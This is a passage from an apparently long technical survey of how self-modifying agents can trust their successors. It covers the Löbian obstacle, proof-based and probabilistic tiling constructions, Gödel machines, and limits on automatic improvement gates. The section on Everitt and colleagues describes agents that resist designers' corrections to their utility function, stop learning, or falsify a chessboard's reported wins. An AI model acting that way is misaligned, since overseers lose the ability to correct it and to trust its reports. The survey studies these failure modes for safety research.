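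By the theorem, if the agent can hand its next k choices to some other efficient program B, the gain it expects from doing so falls to zero or below as time passes. This assumes that the agent learns to value "whatever I choose" as highly as the specific action it will choose, even if another program picked its last few actions. This assumption resembles Faith in Joint Argmax, the condition that UDT 1.0 needed to trust a choice it couldn't foresee. The proof works by induction, first showing that the agent trusts itself with one day's choice, then with two days' choices, and so on up to k.

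The argument has serious limits:

- The utility depends only on the agent's actions, so nothing in the problem can respond to a prediction of them. The agent is in effect a causal one. It takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the formalism can't represent counterlogical mugging at all.
- B has to choose its actions blindly, without looking at the environment or at the agent's beliefs. The proof must replace "whatever B does" with a specific list of actions, so the agent can compare itself only with programs that it can simulate in advance.
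- The number k has to stay fixed. If it grew over time, the agent would need to satisfy more and more conditions at once, and it might never satisfy all of them well enough. A swimmer might be sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach a distant island, and still stay ashore because she doubts that she would keep going.
- The agent needs good estimates of what would happen after actions that it never takes. It gets little evidence about those actions, and the same is true of rewrites that it has never tried.

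The first limit matters most here, because it removes the problems in which an agent would have any reason to be updateless.

Demski and colleagues want a version of UDT that works with logical induction, but they first need to define what such an agent observes. The agent's beliefs change when it thinks for longer, even if it sees nothing new, so they treat its entire list of beliefs as the observation. A policy then assigns an action to each possible list. To choose a policy, the agent needs a probability for each list it might have tomorrow, but a sentence stating tomorrow's whole list is far longer than any sentence to which the agent assigns a probability today.

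Bayesian Logical Induction, an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat, adds rules for these very long sentences. If the agent supposes that tomorrow's list will be Q, it must give every sentence its probability in Q. Each sentence's probability today must also equal the average of its possible probabilities tomorrow, weighted by how likely each list is. Suppose the agent gives an even digit a probability of 0.5 today, and expects to change this to either 0.9 or 0.3 after more thought. It must then give the change to 0.9 a probability of one third, because 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. With these rules, a day's thinking counts as an ordinary Bayesian update on the new list, and an updateless agent can plan for it as it would for a coin toss.

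The rules are still too weak, because they allow an agent to be certain that its probabilities won't change. Demski and colleagues propose further conditions. One is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. Another is that an agent that believes something holds for every number should also believe it of each particular number, even in sentences too long for it to have considered. They hope this will extend the agent's knowledge of the consequences of its actions to the long sentences that describe its policies.

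They conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 work for a bounded reasoner and lead to a more realistic tiling theorem, but they expect even that theorem to be "still woefully unrealistic". Demski and Soto had earlier tried to build UDT on logical induction. Demski and colleagues don't consider the resulting version very good, and the attempt didn't produce a tiling theorem. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, which is unsigned and unreviewed, claims that the amount by which an agent falls short of Faith in Joint Argmax goes to zero on average as the agent learns.

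## A proof-based agent hands over to a stronger prover

An agent that acts only on proofs has no prior to mislead it when it chooses a successor, but it struggles to prove that the successor will reason correctly. This is hardest when the successor can prove more than the agent, and it is hard even when the successor is an exact copy.

A proof-based agent reasons in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. We assume that T includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and what the agent knows about its own machinery and surroundings. The agent has a goal G and performs an act b only after finding a proof in T of the sentence b → G, which means that if it does b, it will achieve G.

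T can also prove things about proofs, because logicians can give every sentence and proof a number. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses this numbering to define a formula that is true of a sentence when some number encodes a proof of it in T. Prov(A) applies this formula to a sentence A and is itself a sentence of arithmetic, whereas T ⊢ A is a statement, made outside the system, that T proves A.

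### What the agent must prove about its successor

Suppose the agent is deciding whether to switch on a successor that has the same goal, reasons in T and acts by the same rule. It might argue as follows:

1. The successor will perform some act b.
2. It will do so only after finding a proof in T of b → G.
3. So Prov(b → G).
4. So b → G.
5. Since the successor does b, it achieves G.

The agent can establish step 2 by reading the successor's code. Step 1 is an extra assumption, which holds if the successor always has some slow but sure method to fall back on. The gap is between steps 3 and 4. To get across it, the agent needs the premise

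Prov(b → G) → (b → G)

for every act b that the successor might choose. In effect, it needs to know that whatever T proves is true, which logicians express by saying that T is sound. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* accordingly describes trust between such agents as a formal proof that the successor's conclusions will be true.

The agent would not need this premise if it checked every line of the successor's proof. But it would then be repeating the successor's work, and would have little reason to build a successor that thinks faster or further ahead.

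An agent that keeps running has the same problem with its future self. Tomorrow it will act on proofs it hasn't found yet, so to show today that those acts will be good, it must again assume that T is sound.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system like T can prove "if A is provable, then A" only when it can already prove A. In symbols,

if T ⊢ Prov(A) → A, then T ⊢ A.

The proof relies on three facts about provability. If T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. T can prove this fact about itself, so T ⊢ Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)). And T can prove that provability carries over from premises to conclusions, so that Prov(A → B) and Prov(A) together give Prov(B). Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out a derivation that runs roughly like this:

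1. Assume that T ⊢ Prov(A) → A.
2. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent, according to T, to "if L is provable, then A".
3. Reasoning inside T, suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then A" is provable too. So is the sentence "L is provable". Hence A is provable.
4. By the assumption in step 1, A follows. So T has proved that if L is provable, then A.
5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T has proved L, and it can therefore prove that L is provable.
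6. By step 4, T proves A.

If A is the sentence 0 = 1, then Prov(A) → A means that T is consistent. A system that proved its own consistency would therefore prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

In the agent's case, A is the statement b → G. If T proved the missing premise for every act b, then T would also prove b → G for every act b, including acts that destroy any chance of achieving G. The agent would then be permitted to do anything. Searching for a better proof of soundness would not help, because any such proof would mean that T is inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

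### Weaker successors and stronger ones

The agent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be PA with the added axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let each later system add the same axioms about the one before it. An agent that reasons in T₅ can prove that T₄ is sound, so it can hand over to an agent that reasons in T₄. That agent can hand over to one that reasons in T₃, and so on. After five handovers, the agent reasons in T₀ and can't approve any successor in this way, not even a copy of itself.

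According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the problem is that systems can prove the soundness only of weaker systems. Starting with a stronger system doesn't solve it. An agent that begins with T₁₀₀₀ can make a thousand changes, but after each one it can prove fewer theorems and so can potentially justify fewer acts. Every change meets the standard of approval by the current procedure, but by the performance standard the agent can only stay level or get worse.

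Moving to a stronger theory is harder. Suppose an agent that reasons in T could hand over to a successor that reasons in T + Con(T), where Con(T) is the sentence that T is consistent. The successor could justify every act that the agent can, and some others. For example, suppose a pump will flood a cellar if a certain program ever finds a contradiction in T. An agent that wants the cellar to stay dry can't prove in T that leaving the pump connected is safe, but its successor could prove this in one line.

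To approve the successor, the agent would need to prove that every theorem of T + Con(T) is true. These include all the theorems of T, so the agent would need the same premise it needs to approve an exact copy of itself, which Löb's theorem shows it can't prove. It would also need to prove Con(T), which it can't do either.

The agent has a reason to be cautious, because adding a true axiom to a system that already contains a false one can make the system inconsistent. Suppose T is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't refute the new axiom. T is therefore consistent, and Con(T) is true. But T proves that PA is inconsistent, and hence that T is too, so T + Con(T) contains a contradiction and can prove anything. A successor that reasoned in T + Con(T) could prove that any act is permitted. An agent can't rule out a flaw like this by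 reasoning within its own system.

A designer who believes that T is sound has just as much reason to believe that T + Con(T) is sound, and can install the stronger system in the agent. The upgrade is then an improvement by the performance standard, even though the agent's current procedure could never have approved it.

### A descent that never reaches the bottom

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for endless chains of agents in which every agent can justify switching on the next and none falls below a fixed strength. One of their two logical constructions, sometimes nicknamed the waterfall, is an infinite sequence of systems in which each system contains PA and proves the soundness of the next.

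A version of it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. For each n, let Tₙ be PA plus these axioms: whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, unless some number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. (The theories are now numbered so that T₁ comes after T₀ and is no stronger.) If ZFC is consistent, no number up to n encodes such a proof. Tₙ can prove this by checking each number, and can therefore prove that Tₙ₊₁ is sound.

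These systems aren't obviously consistent, since they seem to depend on one another in an endless chain. But suppose that ZFC were inconsistent, and that N were the smallest number encoding a contradiction. The extra axioms of T_N would then add nothing to PA, and the systems before it would form a finite chain ending in PA, so they would be consistent. ZFC can prove all this. If T₀ contained a contradiction, ZFC could prove that too, and therefore prove that the chain isn't finite and that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZFC can't prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too, and the same argument works for every later system.

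Each agent in this sequence can approve its successor, and every agent has all of PA. Strangely, each agent trusts the next only because none of the numbers it has checked encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, even though the goal may have nothing to do with set theory.

The sequence also allows agents to put off a task forever. Suppose the goal is for someone to eventually press a button, and each agent can either press it or switch on a successor. Agent 0 reasons that agent 1 will do something, that agent 1 will act only on a proof in T₁ that its action leads to someone pressing the button, and that T₁ is sound. So agent 0 may switch on agent 1, and every later agent may switch on its own successor for the same reason. If they all prefer to do this, nobody ever presses the button.

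In that case agent 0 has proved something false, so the systems, though consistent, aren't sound. Having each Tₙ prove only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent avoids this. All the systems are then sound, but an agent can trust its successor only with goals whose failure would show up at a definite moment, such as an alarm never ringing. Pressing the button isn't such a goal, because there is never a moment when the agents have failed to press it for good.

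### A parameter that counts down

The other construction, which Benja Fallenstein proposed, uses a single system and a new symbol κ. The symbol stands for a whole number that the system never specifies. The system contains PA and, for every sentence A(κ), the axiom

κ > 0 → (Prov(A(κ)) → A(κ − 1)).

If κ is above zero, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the system doesn't assert that its own theorems are true exactly as stated.

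One can check from outside that the axioms are safe. If κ is 0, they have no effect, and every theorem is true. If κ is 1, they require only that the theorems be true when κ is 0, which they are. By induction, every theorem is true for every whole number κ.

The construction suits goals that an agent has to maintain day by day. Suppose an agent acts only on a proof that no alarm will ring today or in the next κ days, and hands over to a successor tomorrow. The successor will act only on a proof that no alarm will ring on its first day or in the κ days after that. Today's agent can rely on the successor's proof with κ − 1 in place of κ, so it knows that no alarm will ring on the successor's first day or in the κ − 1 days after it, which are the κ days after today. If today's agent can also show that no alarm will ring today, it has met its own condition, and its successor can reason the same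 way. Every agent uses the same system and the same rule, so in this case handing over weakens neither.

It works less well for a goal with no time limit, such as getting a bridge built. Suppose the successor acts on a proof that "if κ > 0, this act gets the bridge built". The agent that switches it on can rely on this only for κ − 1, so the most it can prove is that switching on the successor gets the bridge built if κ > 1. The number in the condition therefore falls by 1 with each hand-over. If the original agent accepts "if κ > 10", there can be at most ten hand-overs before the condition reaches "if κ > 0" and the chain has to stop. This prevents the agents from putting off the bridge for ever, but it again limits the number of rewrites.

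The agents also achieve more than they can prove. An observer can see that the alarm will never ring, since the agents' theorems hold for every κ. But the agents can prove only that it won't ring for κ days, because the axioms about κ prevent them from generalising to all numbers.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that both constructions got around the obstacle but only partly answered the underlying question of how a coherent agent can trust its own reasoning. They also left open how a self-modifying agent that works with probabilities should decide. Later work covered more settings but did not remove these doubts. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, reports that he and Fallenstein had shown that some proof-based agents can license successors similar to themselves if they can prove certain basic properties of their environment. He then gives a similar proof for causal graphs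 with a particular structure.

### Acting on what is assertible

One possible way around the obstacle is to let the agent act on a proof that A is provable, as well as on a proof of A. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows how much this helps, using problems mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

Under the new rule, an agent whose assistant searches for proofs in T can act when the assistant reports a proof of A, without checking every line. The agent can also act when it has a short proof that A is provable, even if any proof of A itself would be astronomically long.

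It fails when the agent has proved that either A is true or A is provable. Both possibilities should permit the act, but the agent may be unable to prove either one. It also fails for general statements, because the agent may know that A(n) is provable for every n and still be unable to prove that A(n) holds for every n. For example, let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". T can show that every such sentence is provable. If n doesn't encode a proof of 0 = 1, a calculation will confirm it, and if n does, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could infer from this that A(n) holds for every n, it would have proved its own consistency.

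The agent also cannot delete every mention of provability. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Without the references to proof, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

Weaver instead adds a notion of assertibility. A sentence A is assertible, which he writes as □A, if it has a perfect rational justification. One may infer □A from A, but not in general A from □A, because that would endorse every possible justification at once, including those that depend on the endorsement itself. He also drops the rule that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false, so he works in intuitionistic logic.

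A self-referential sentence shows why he needs these restrictions. Let L be "L is not assertible". If L were true, the permitted inference would make it assertible, contradicting L, so L is false. With the general principle □L → L, it would follow that L isn't assertible. But that is L itself, so the system would be contradictory. Without that principle, the argument stops at "L is false".

Weaver's system has an axiom that its main axioms are all assertible. The system can work through a proof line by line to show that everything it proves is assertible, and also that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem, because the system still can't prove that it is consistent. Weaver also proves that if the underlying arithmetical system is sound, his system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or that such a sentence is assertible. It isn't enough for the underlying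 system to be consistent. For example, if it is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, the resulting system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

The agent now follows what Weaver calls the box rule, under which □A permits any act that A permits. This rule settles all the cases above. For instance, if A is true or provable, A is assertible either way, so the agent may act.

### Handing over the power to act

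Weaver points out that delegating action is harder than accepting a report, because the agent has to endorse every judgement its successor might make instead of one particular result. One way to avoid this is to let the successor think but not act, which makes it an assistant again. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean preventing it from changing some of its code.

Researchers of self-improving systems disagree about the value of such a fixed part. It would make a theory much simpler, and the machine could still become very capable. But a powerful learning process might produce subsystems that have their own reasons to rewrite the machine, so someone would have to show that this can't happen.

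If the successor must be able to act, Weaver uses his own countdown. He adds a constant κᵢ for each agent i in the chain, each one less than the constant before it (κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1). Agent i acts only if it can prove that its act makes the statement "the agents achieve G" assertible κᵢ times over, meaning it is assertible that the statement is assertible, and so on.

Agent 1 knows that agent 2 will act only on a proof that its act makes G assertible κ₂ times over. Whatever the system proves is assertible, which adds one more layer of assertibility. Agent 1 can therefore prove that switching on agent 2 makes G assertible κ₂ + 1 times over, which is κ₁ times. This is the proof agent 1 needs to switch on agent 2. Agent 2 can approve agent 3 in the same way, and all the agents reason in the same system.

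The constants can't be ordinary whole numbers, because counting down by one from any whole number eventually reaches zero. The axioms are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and whole numbers can satisfy any finite part of the chain. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as a very large, unspecified number. He admits that his solution is nonstandard, like those of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, and doubts that the problem has a standard solution unless someone restates it.

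Weaver's agents can also put off a task forever. Agent 1 only has to show that agent 2 will do something, and switching on agent 3 counts. Each agent could switch on the next without any of them pressing the button, even though each has a valid proof that pressing it is assertible κᵢ times over. Weaver's guarantee against false conclusions applies only to ordinary numbers of layers, so it doesn't prevent this.

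### Logics of knowledge and belief

Ahrenbach finds the same obstacle in logics that philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to describe rational agents. In these logics, K stands for "the agent knows that" and B for "the agent believes that". Löb's theorem holds for K if the agent can consider self-referential sentences, knows everything the logic proves, knows what follows from what it knows, and knows that it knows whatever it knows (positive introspection). The theorem holds for B under the same conditions, with "believes" in place of "knows".

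Most of the standard logics meet these conditions once they allow self-reference. They also contain either a truth axiom, by which whatever the agent knows is true, or a consistency axiom, by which it never believes a contradiction. Löb's theorem makes a logic with either axiom inconsistent. In S5, for example, the agent knows that whatever it knows is true, so by Löb's theorem it knows every sentence, including false ones, which contradicts the truth axiom.

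| Logic | What it describes | Where positive introspection comes from | Axiom that clashes with Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | Knowledge | Follows from other axioms | Truth |
| Hintikka's S4 | Knowledge | An axiom | Truth |
| KD45 | Belief | An axiom | Consistency |
| Kraus and Lehmann's system | Both | Follows from other axioms | Truth for knowledge, consistency for belief |

Ahrenbach offers two replacement logics that keep truth and consistency but give up introspection. An agent may know something without knowing that it does, and may fail to know something without realising it. In exchange, he restricts what the agent can believe. In the stronger logic, the agent believes a claim only if its beliefs are consistent with its knowing that claim. In the weaker one, only its knowledge has to be consistent with this. He argues that these logics suit human-like agents, who lack perfect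 information about their environment. He considers giving up the truth axiom instead, but thinks this would need a substantial philosophical defence.

The repair isn't enough if the agent can consider every self-referential sentence. Let M be "the agent does not know M". By the truth axiom, if the agent knew M, then M would be true and the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know M. But then M is true, and the logic has just proved it, so the agent knows M. This old contradiction, called the paradox of the knower, doesn't depend on introspection. Ahrenbach's proof that his logics avoid Löb's theorem applies to their ordinary formulas, which don't include sentences like M. S5 is also consistent without such sentences.

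His approach wouldn't help a proof-based agent in any case. If a system contains PA and defines proof in the usual way, the counterpart of positive introspection is a theorem about arithmetic, so the agent can't give it up.

### When certainty gives way to probability

An agent that assigns probabilities to sentences can avoid the obstacle more simply. Christiano's framework for reasoning about one's own probabilities works because the agent never knows them with perfect precision. The obvious counterpart to Löb's theorem would be that, for any probability p ≤ 1, an agent that can prove "if I give A probability at least p, then A" can also prove A.

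The usual proof fails at step 3, where T goes from "L is provable" to "it is provable that L is provable". With probabilities, an agent that gives L a probability of at least 90% may be nearly certain only that it gives L at least 89.9%. The margin can be as small as one likes but not zero, and the rest of the proof requires the two figures to be equal.

No other proof could work, because the counterpart to Löb's theorem has a counterexample. Let F be a contradiction. The agent can disprove F, and it knows that its probabilities for F and not-F add up to 1, so it can prove that it gives F a probability below 90%. It can therefore prove "if I give F at least 90%, then F", because the condition is false. If the counterpart to Löb's theorem held, the agent would have to be able to prove F. At the corresponding step, a proof-based agent would have to prove that T doesn't prove F, which Gödel's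 theorem rules out.

Two agents with identical systems of this kind can trust each other to within a margin as small as they like. The total margin can also stay small over a long chain of hand-overs. If the first hand-over lowers confidence by 0.5%, the next by 0.25%, and each later one by half as much as the one before, the total loss over infinitely many hand-overs is only 1%. The main drawback is that the original proof shows that suitable probabilities exist without giving a way to compute them.

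Some researchers have since lost interest in the purely logical approach. They think results about probability can be strong enough, with solutions that look less suspicious than a descending κ. They also think expected value describes how agents choose better than proofs about every act do. They would rather prove that the system as a whole is safe and that its safety tiles. They still expect reasoning like Löb's to help explain how agents cooperate.

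The tiling theorems for UDT belong to this newer approach. No theorem of logic prevents an agent from expecting its later choices to be good, but Demski and colleagues had to assume that the agent expects this.

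## Machines that check each rewrite before accepting it

An agent that doesn't assume its later choices will be good could check every proposed rewrite and accept only those that pass. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the best-known design of this kind, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

### The Gödel machine

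The machine contains a proof searcher, which keeps looking for theorems about the machine's own code. When the searcher proves that a change would increase expected utility, the machine makes that change permanently. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, point out that Schmidhuber's analysis also accounts for the reward the machine could have earned with the time and computing power it used for the search. The machine has only one life, so it can't try out a rewrite and then start again.

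This rule is a strict version of approval by the current procedure, because the machine must also be able to derive the improvement from its axioms. But the axioms determine what "expected utility" means. Suppose they define it by causal consequences, and the machine expects one early and one late predictor. At 7am it could prove that son-of-CDT is better than its present code, so it would install son-of-CDT. It could never prove that LDT was better still, because by its own axioms LDT is worth slightly less. The proof guarantees the arithmetic, but it can't correct the theory of counterfactuals that the machine started with. (If the new code also acts on proofs, the machine faces the Löbian obstacle as well.)

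### No test accepts exactly the improvements

A machine could use another test instead of a proof, such as a suite of trial problems or a second program that reviews the code. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that every automatic test has a limit. They treat each agent as a program that scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. One program is a strict improvement on another if it scores higher.

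A gate is a program that reads the code of the current agent p and a proposed replacement q, and always halts, either accepting or rejecting q. The gate is sound if it accepts only strict improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. Provably, no gate is both sound and complete.

To prove this, let p be a program that outputs 0. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, makes it possible to write a program that uses its own source code. So one can write a q that runs the gate on p and q, and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

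- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate isn't sound.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the gate isn't complete.

The same argument applies to any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. An agent's average payoff over a class of fair problems is such a score, because it depends on what the agent does and would do, not on how its code works. So no machine can reliably determine, for every decision procedure it might adopt, whether that procedure would earn more than its present one.

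Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can settle any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit example of a program that defeats the gate. They also show that no searcher can meet the weaker requirement of finding one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains any. Let the first proposal be a program that runs the searcher on this very list, outputs 0 if the searcher picks it, and outputs 1 otherwise. The other proposals are all copies of p. If the searcher picks the first proposal, that proposal is no better than p. If it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement.

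Several ways of avoiding the theorem fail:

- **Randomness.** Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the right verdict at least two thirds of the time. A deterministic program could work through every sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict, and it would then be the sound and complete gate that the theorem rules out.
- **Secrecy.** If nobody can see the gate's code, it is harder to write a program that defeats it. But such a program still exists, and someone who watches enough verdicts may learn to predict the gate.
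- **Memory.** A gate may change as it handles more proposals, but in each state it can be in, some program defeats it.

A check that relies on a person's judgment isn't a program in the sense the theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. This doesn't show that people judge rewrites well.

### Improvements the machine will miss

It is easy to make a gate sound by rejecting every rewrite, or complete by accepting every rewrite. The Gödel machine is more useful, and it is sound if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many improvements.

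There are infinitely many true improvements that the machine can never accept. A program can list every improvement it could accept by listing every theorem that follows from the machine's axioms. If the machine missed only finitely many true improvements, adding them would make this list complete. But no program can list all the true improvements, because confirming that q improves on p requires confirming that p never outputs 1, and p might run forever with no sign that it will.

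The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every program. It doesn't imply that the improvements a machine misses are the ones that matter when it chooses a decision procedure. The advantage of the particular procedure it needs may still be provable.

### Setting a time limit

The guarantees hold again if the gate ignores anything that happens after a fixed time. If it runs each of a finite number of candidates for at most T steps, it can try them all and pick one that scores better within that limit. The trick in the proof no longer works, because checking all the candidates takes the gate more than T steps. A candidate that runs the gate before answering will run out of time and score 0.

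But the gate is now sound only for the score it measures, and the true score can fall while that one rises. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of programs that involves no self-reference and no adversary. Suppose the original program solves all ten tasks in a set, but too slowly. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and makes it fail another that it used to solve slowly. After five updates, it solves five tasks in time and fails the other five. The measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has dropped from ten to five.

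In the earlier example with procedures P1, P2 and P3, approved steps led to a bad outcome because each new procedure brought a new standard. Here the standard stays the same, and the loss comes from what it doesn't measure. A gate with a longer time limit would detect the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger budget. They leave open how far the true score could fall if the proposals adapt to the schedule.

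### Three ways for an agent to value its future

A gate uses a score it is given. An agent that judges its own rewrites also has to decide which utility function to judge them by, since a rewrite might change that function, and whether to consider how a rewrite will change its later choices. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter study these questions in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*.

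Everitt and his co-authors model an agent that, at each step, chooses an action in the world and its policy or utility function for the next step. Its utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and it multiplies utility k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so its expected total is at most 1/(1 − γ). They compare three agents.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to choose later actions | What it does about self-modification |
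|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Its present policy or a later one | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | Is indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | The policy it will have after any rewrite | Makes only harmless changes |

They illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It gets utility for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens.

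The hedonistic agent types the command because it will then judge every future to be perfect, which by its own calculation gives it the maximum utility, 1/(1 − γ). After that it has no reason to play well, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility function.

The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on playing as it does now, so it sees no difference between typing the command and not typing it. It may type the command, or damage its own circuits, by accident. A designer could easily build such an agent by treating it as separate from the world, so that its actions can never affect the agent itself.

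The realistic agent foresees that typing the command would make it play worse. It judges that outcome by its present utility function, which still values winning, so it doesn't type the command.

Everitt and his co-authors prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally, as judged by the original utility function. Suppose the agent were about to adopt a new policy that would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so it expects less utility from the new policy than from the original. Adopting the new policy therefore can't be optimal. The result covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a later policy might still contain terrible instructions for situations that can't arise.

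Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that, under some usual assumptions, agents won't change their utility functions even when they can. His agents modify themselves only for a strict gain, because, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues, a change that brings no improvement isn't worth the effort. Everitt and colleagues drop that requirement and let the agent choose freely between equally good options. They also point out that Hibbard's result holds for ignorant agents, so it doesn't show that such agents are safe.

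### What the safety result assumes

The agent must be a perfect optimiser and must know exactly what each self-modification will do. Its utility and its predictions must also satisfy modification independence, the counterpart of Policy Fairness in the theorems about UDT. The condition on predictions rules out cases where what the agent later sees depends on how it rewrote itself. For example, the agent might rewrite itself at 7am, before a predictor scans its code at 8am and fills a box accordingly. Because the model excludes such cases, it leaves out the reason a causal agent had for adopting son-of-CDT.

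The result also implies that the agent will protect its original utility function even if that function is wrong. If the designers made a mistake and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they meant the agent to learn its utility function gradually, it will want to rewrite itself to stop learning, because it judges the future by the function it has now. It may also remove any tendency to explore that lowers its expected utility, even though exploring might have shown that its beliefs were wrong.

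The result also does not stop the chess player from cheating in other ways, such as altering the program that runs the chessboard so that it reports a win. The agent's utility function would then be intact, but the information going into it would be false.

### Small errors over many rewrites

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* replaces the perfect optimiser with one that makes small mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak call an agent an ε-optimiser if the expected discounted utility of its choice is at most ε below that of the best choice.

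Suppose γ is 0.9, so the maximum is 10, and ε is 0.01. At each step, the agent can choose a good action, worth 1, or a bad one, worth 0. Each of its first 66 policies chooses the good action and installs the next policy. The 67th policy and all later ones choose the bad action.

Discounted to the start, the losses are worth only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is less than 0.01, so the agent begins as an ε-optimiser. By step 67, it is losing everything it could have had from then on. An agent that couldn't modify itself and remained an ε-optimiser throughout would never lose more than 0.01 of its remaining value.

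If an agent loses δ from step t onwards, the loss counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ at the start. An ε-optimiser can lose at most ε, measured from the start, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. In the example, this bound grows from 0.01 at the first step to about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and reaches the maximum possible loss of 10 at step 67. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same ε, the maximum is 100 and the bound takes more than 900 steps to reach it.

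Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak then consider agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. An agent's utility function may be off by up to ε at each step, or its beliefs may misjudge the probability of what it will see next by up to ε. It may also be impatient, discounting the future by γ when the correct factor is a larger number γ*. In the table, k is −1/log₂γ, the number of steps after which the agent gives utility half its full weight. The last column uses γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, with γ* = 0.95 for the impatient agent.

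| Imperfection | Bound on the value lost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices, after t steps | The smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 out of 10 by step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 out of 10 |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 out of 10 |
| Too much discounting | About (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*) | 8.5 out of 20 |

Only the first bound grows with time. An agent with wrong knowledge may lose a lot, but it never approves a rewrite that looks worse by its own beliefs and utility function. Its successors therefore keep making the same mistake, but it doesn't get larger. If an agent has all four imperfections, one can add the bounds.

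These worst cases don't imply that a typical agent will deteriorate this way. The model lets the agent modify itself without limit and gives nobody else any power to correct it. How much the first bound matters depends on why the agent discounts. If utility in the distant future really is worth almost nothing, the losses are as small as they looked at the start. But if the designers added discounting only to make the calculations manageable, they care about step 67 as much as about step 1.

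In this model, an agent that knows it makes mistakes may not become more cautious, because its reasoning about those mistakes is subject to the same error.

### Gaining utility and losing the ability to learn

A rewrite can also damage an agent's ability to find out whether later rewrites are improvements. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility-learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They study an agent that, like the Gödel machine, makes a change only after proving that it raises utility. But the proof covers only the immediate gain, measured on the limited evidence the agent already has.

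One of their examples involves an agent that learns to predict a label, +1 or −1, from a number between −1 and 1. It predicts using the sign of a polynomial of degree d, and can raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility. Suppose it has 20 examples and its utility rises as it fits them more closely. A polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels on 20 different points, even labels chosen by coin toss. If each increase in degree improves the fit a little, the agent will approve them all. If the labels are coin tosses, it will then match all 20 examples but predict new labels no better than chance.

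The problem is that the capacity of the agent's class of possible predictors grows. A standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. An agent can learn reliably from a class if, given enough examples, it will very probably find a predictor almost as good as the best in the class, whatever process produces the examples.

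Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this ability if and only if there is a fixed limit on the combined capacity of all the classes of predictors it could reach by rewriting itself. The limit has to apply to the union of these classes, because the union may be too large to learn from even if each class is small enough. An agent can safely switch between methods of searching the same class, because this doesn't change which predictors are available.

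They propose a rule with two gates, and a rewrite must pass both:

- **The validation gate.** The new version must do better than the old one by at least a margin τ on a separate sample that the agent didn't train on. If every estimate from this sample is within τ/2 of the truth, an apparent gain of more than τ must be a real one.
- **The capacity gate.** The new version must stay within a family whose capacity is at most K(m), a limit that depends on the number m of training examples.

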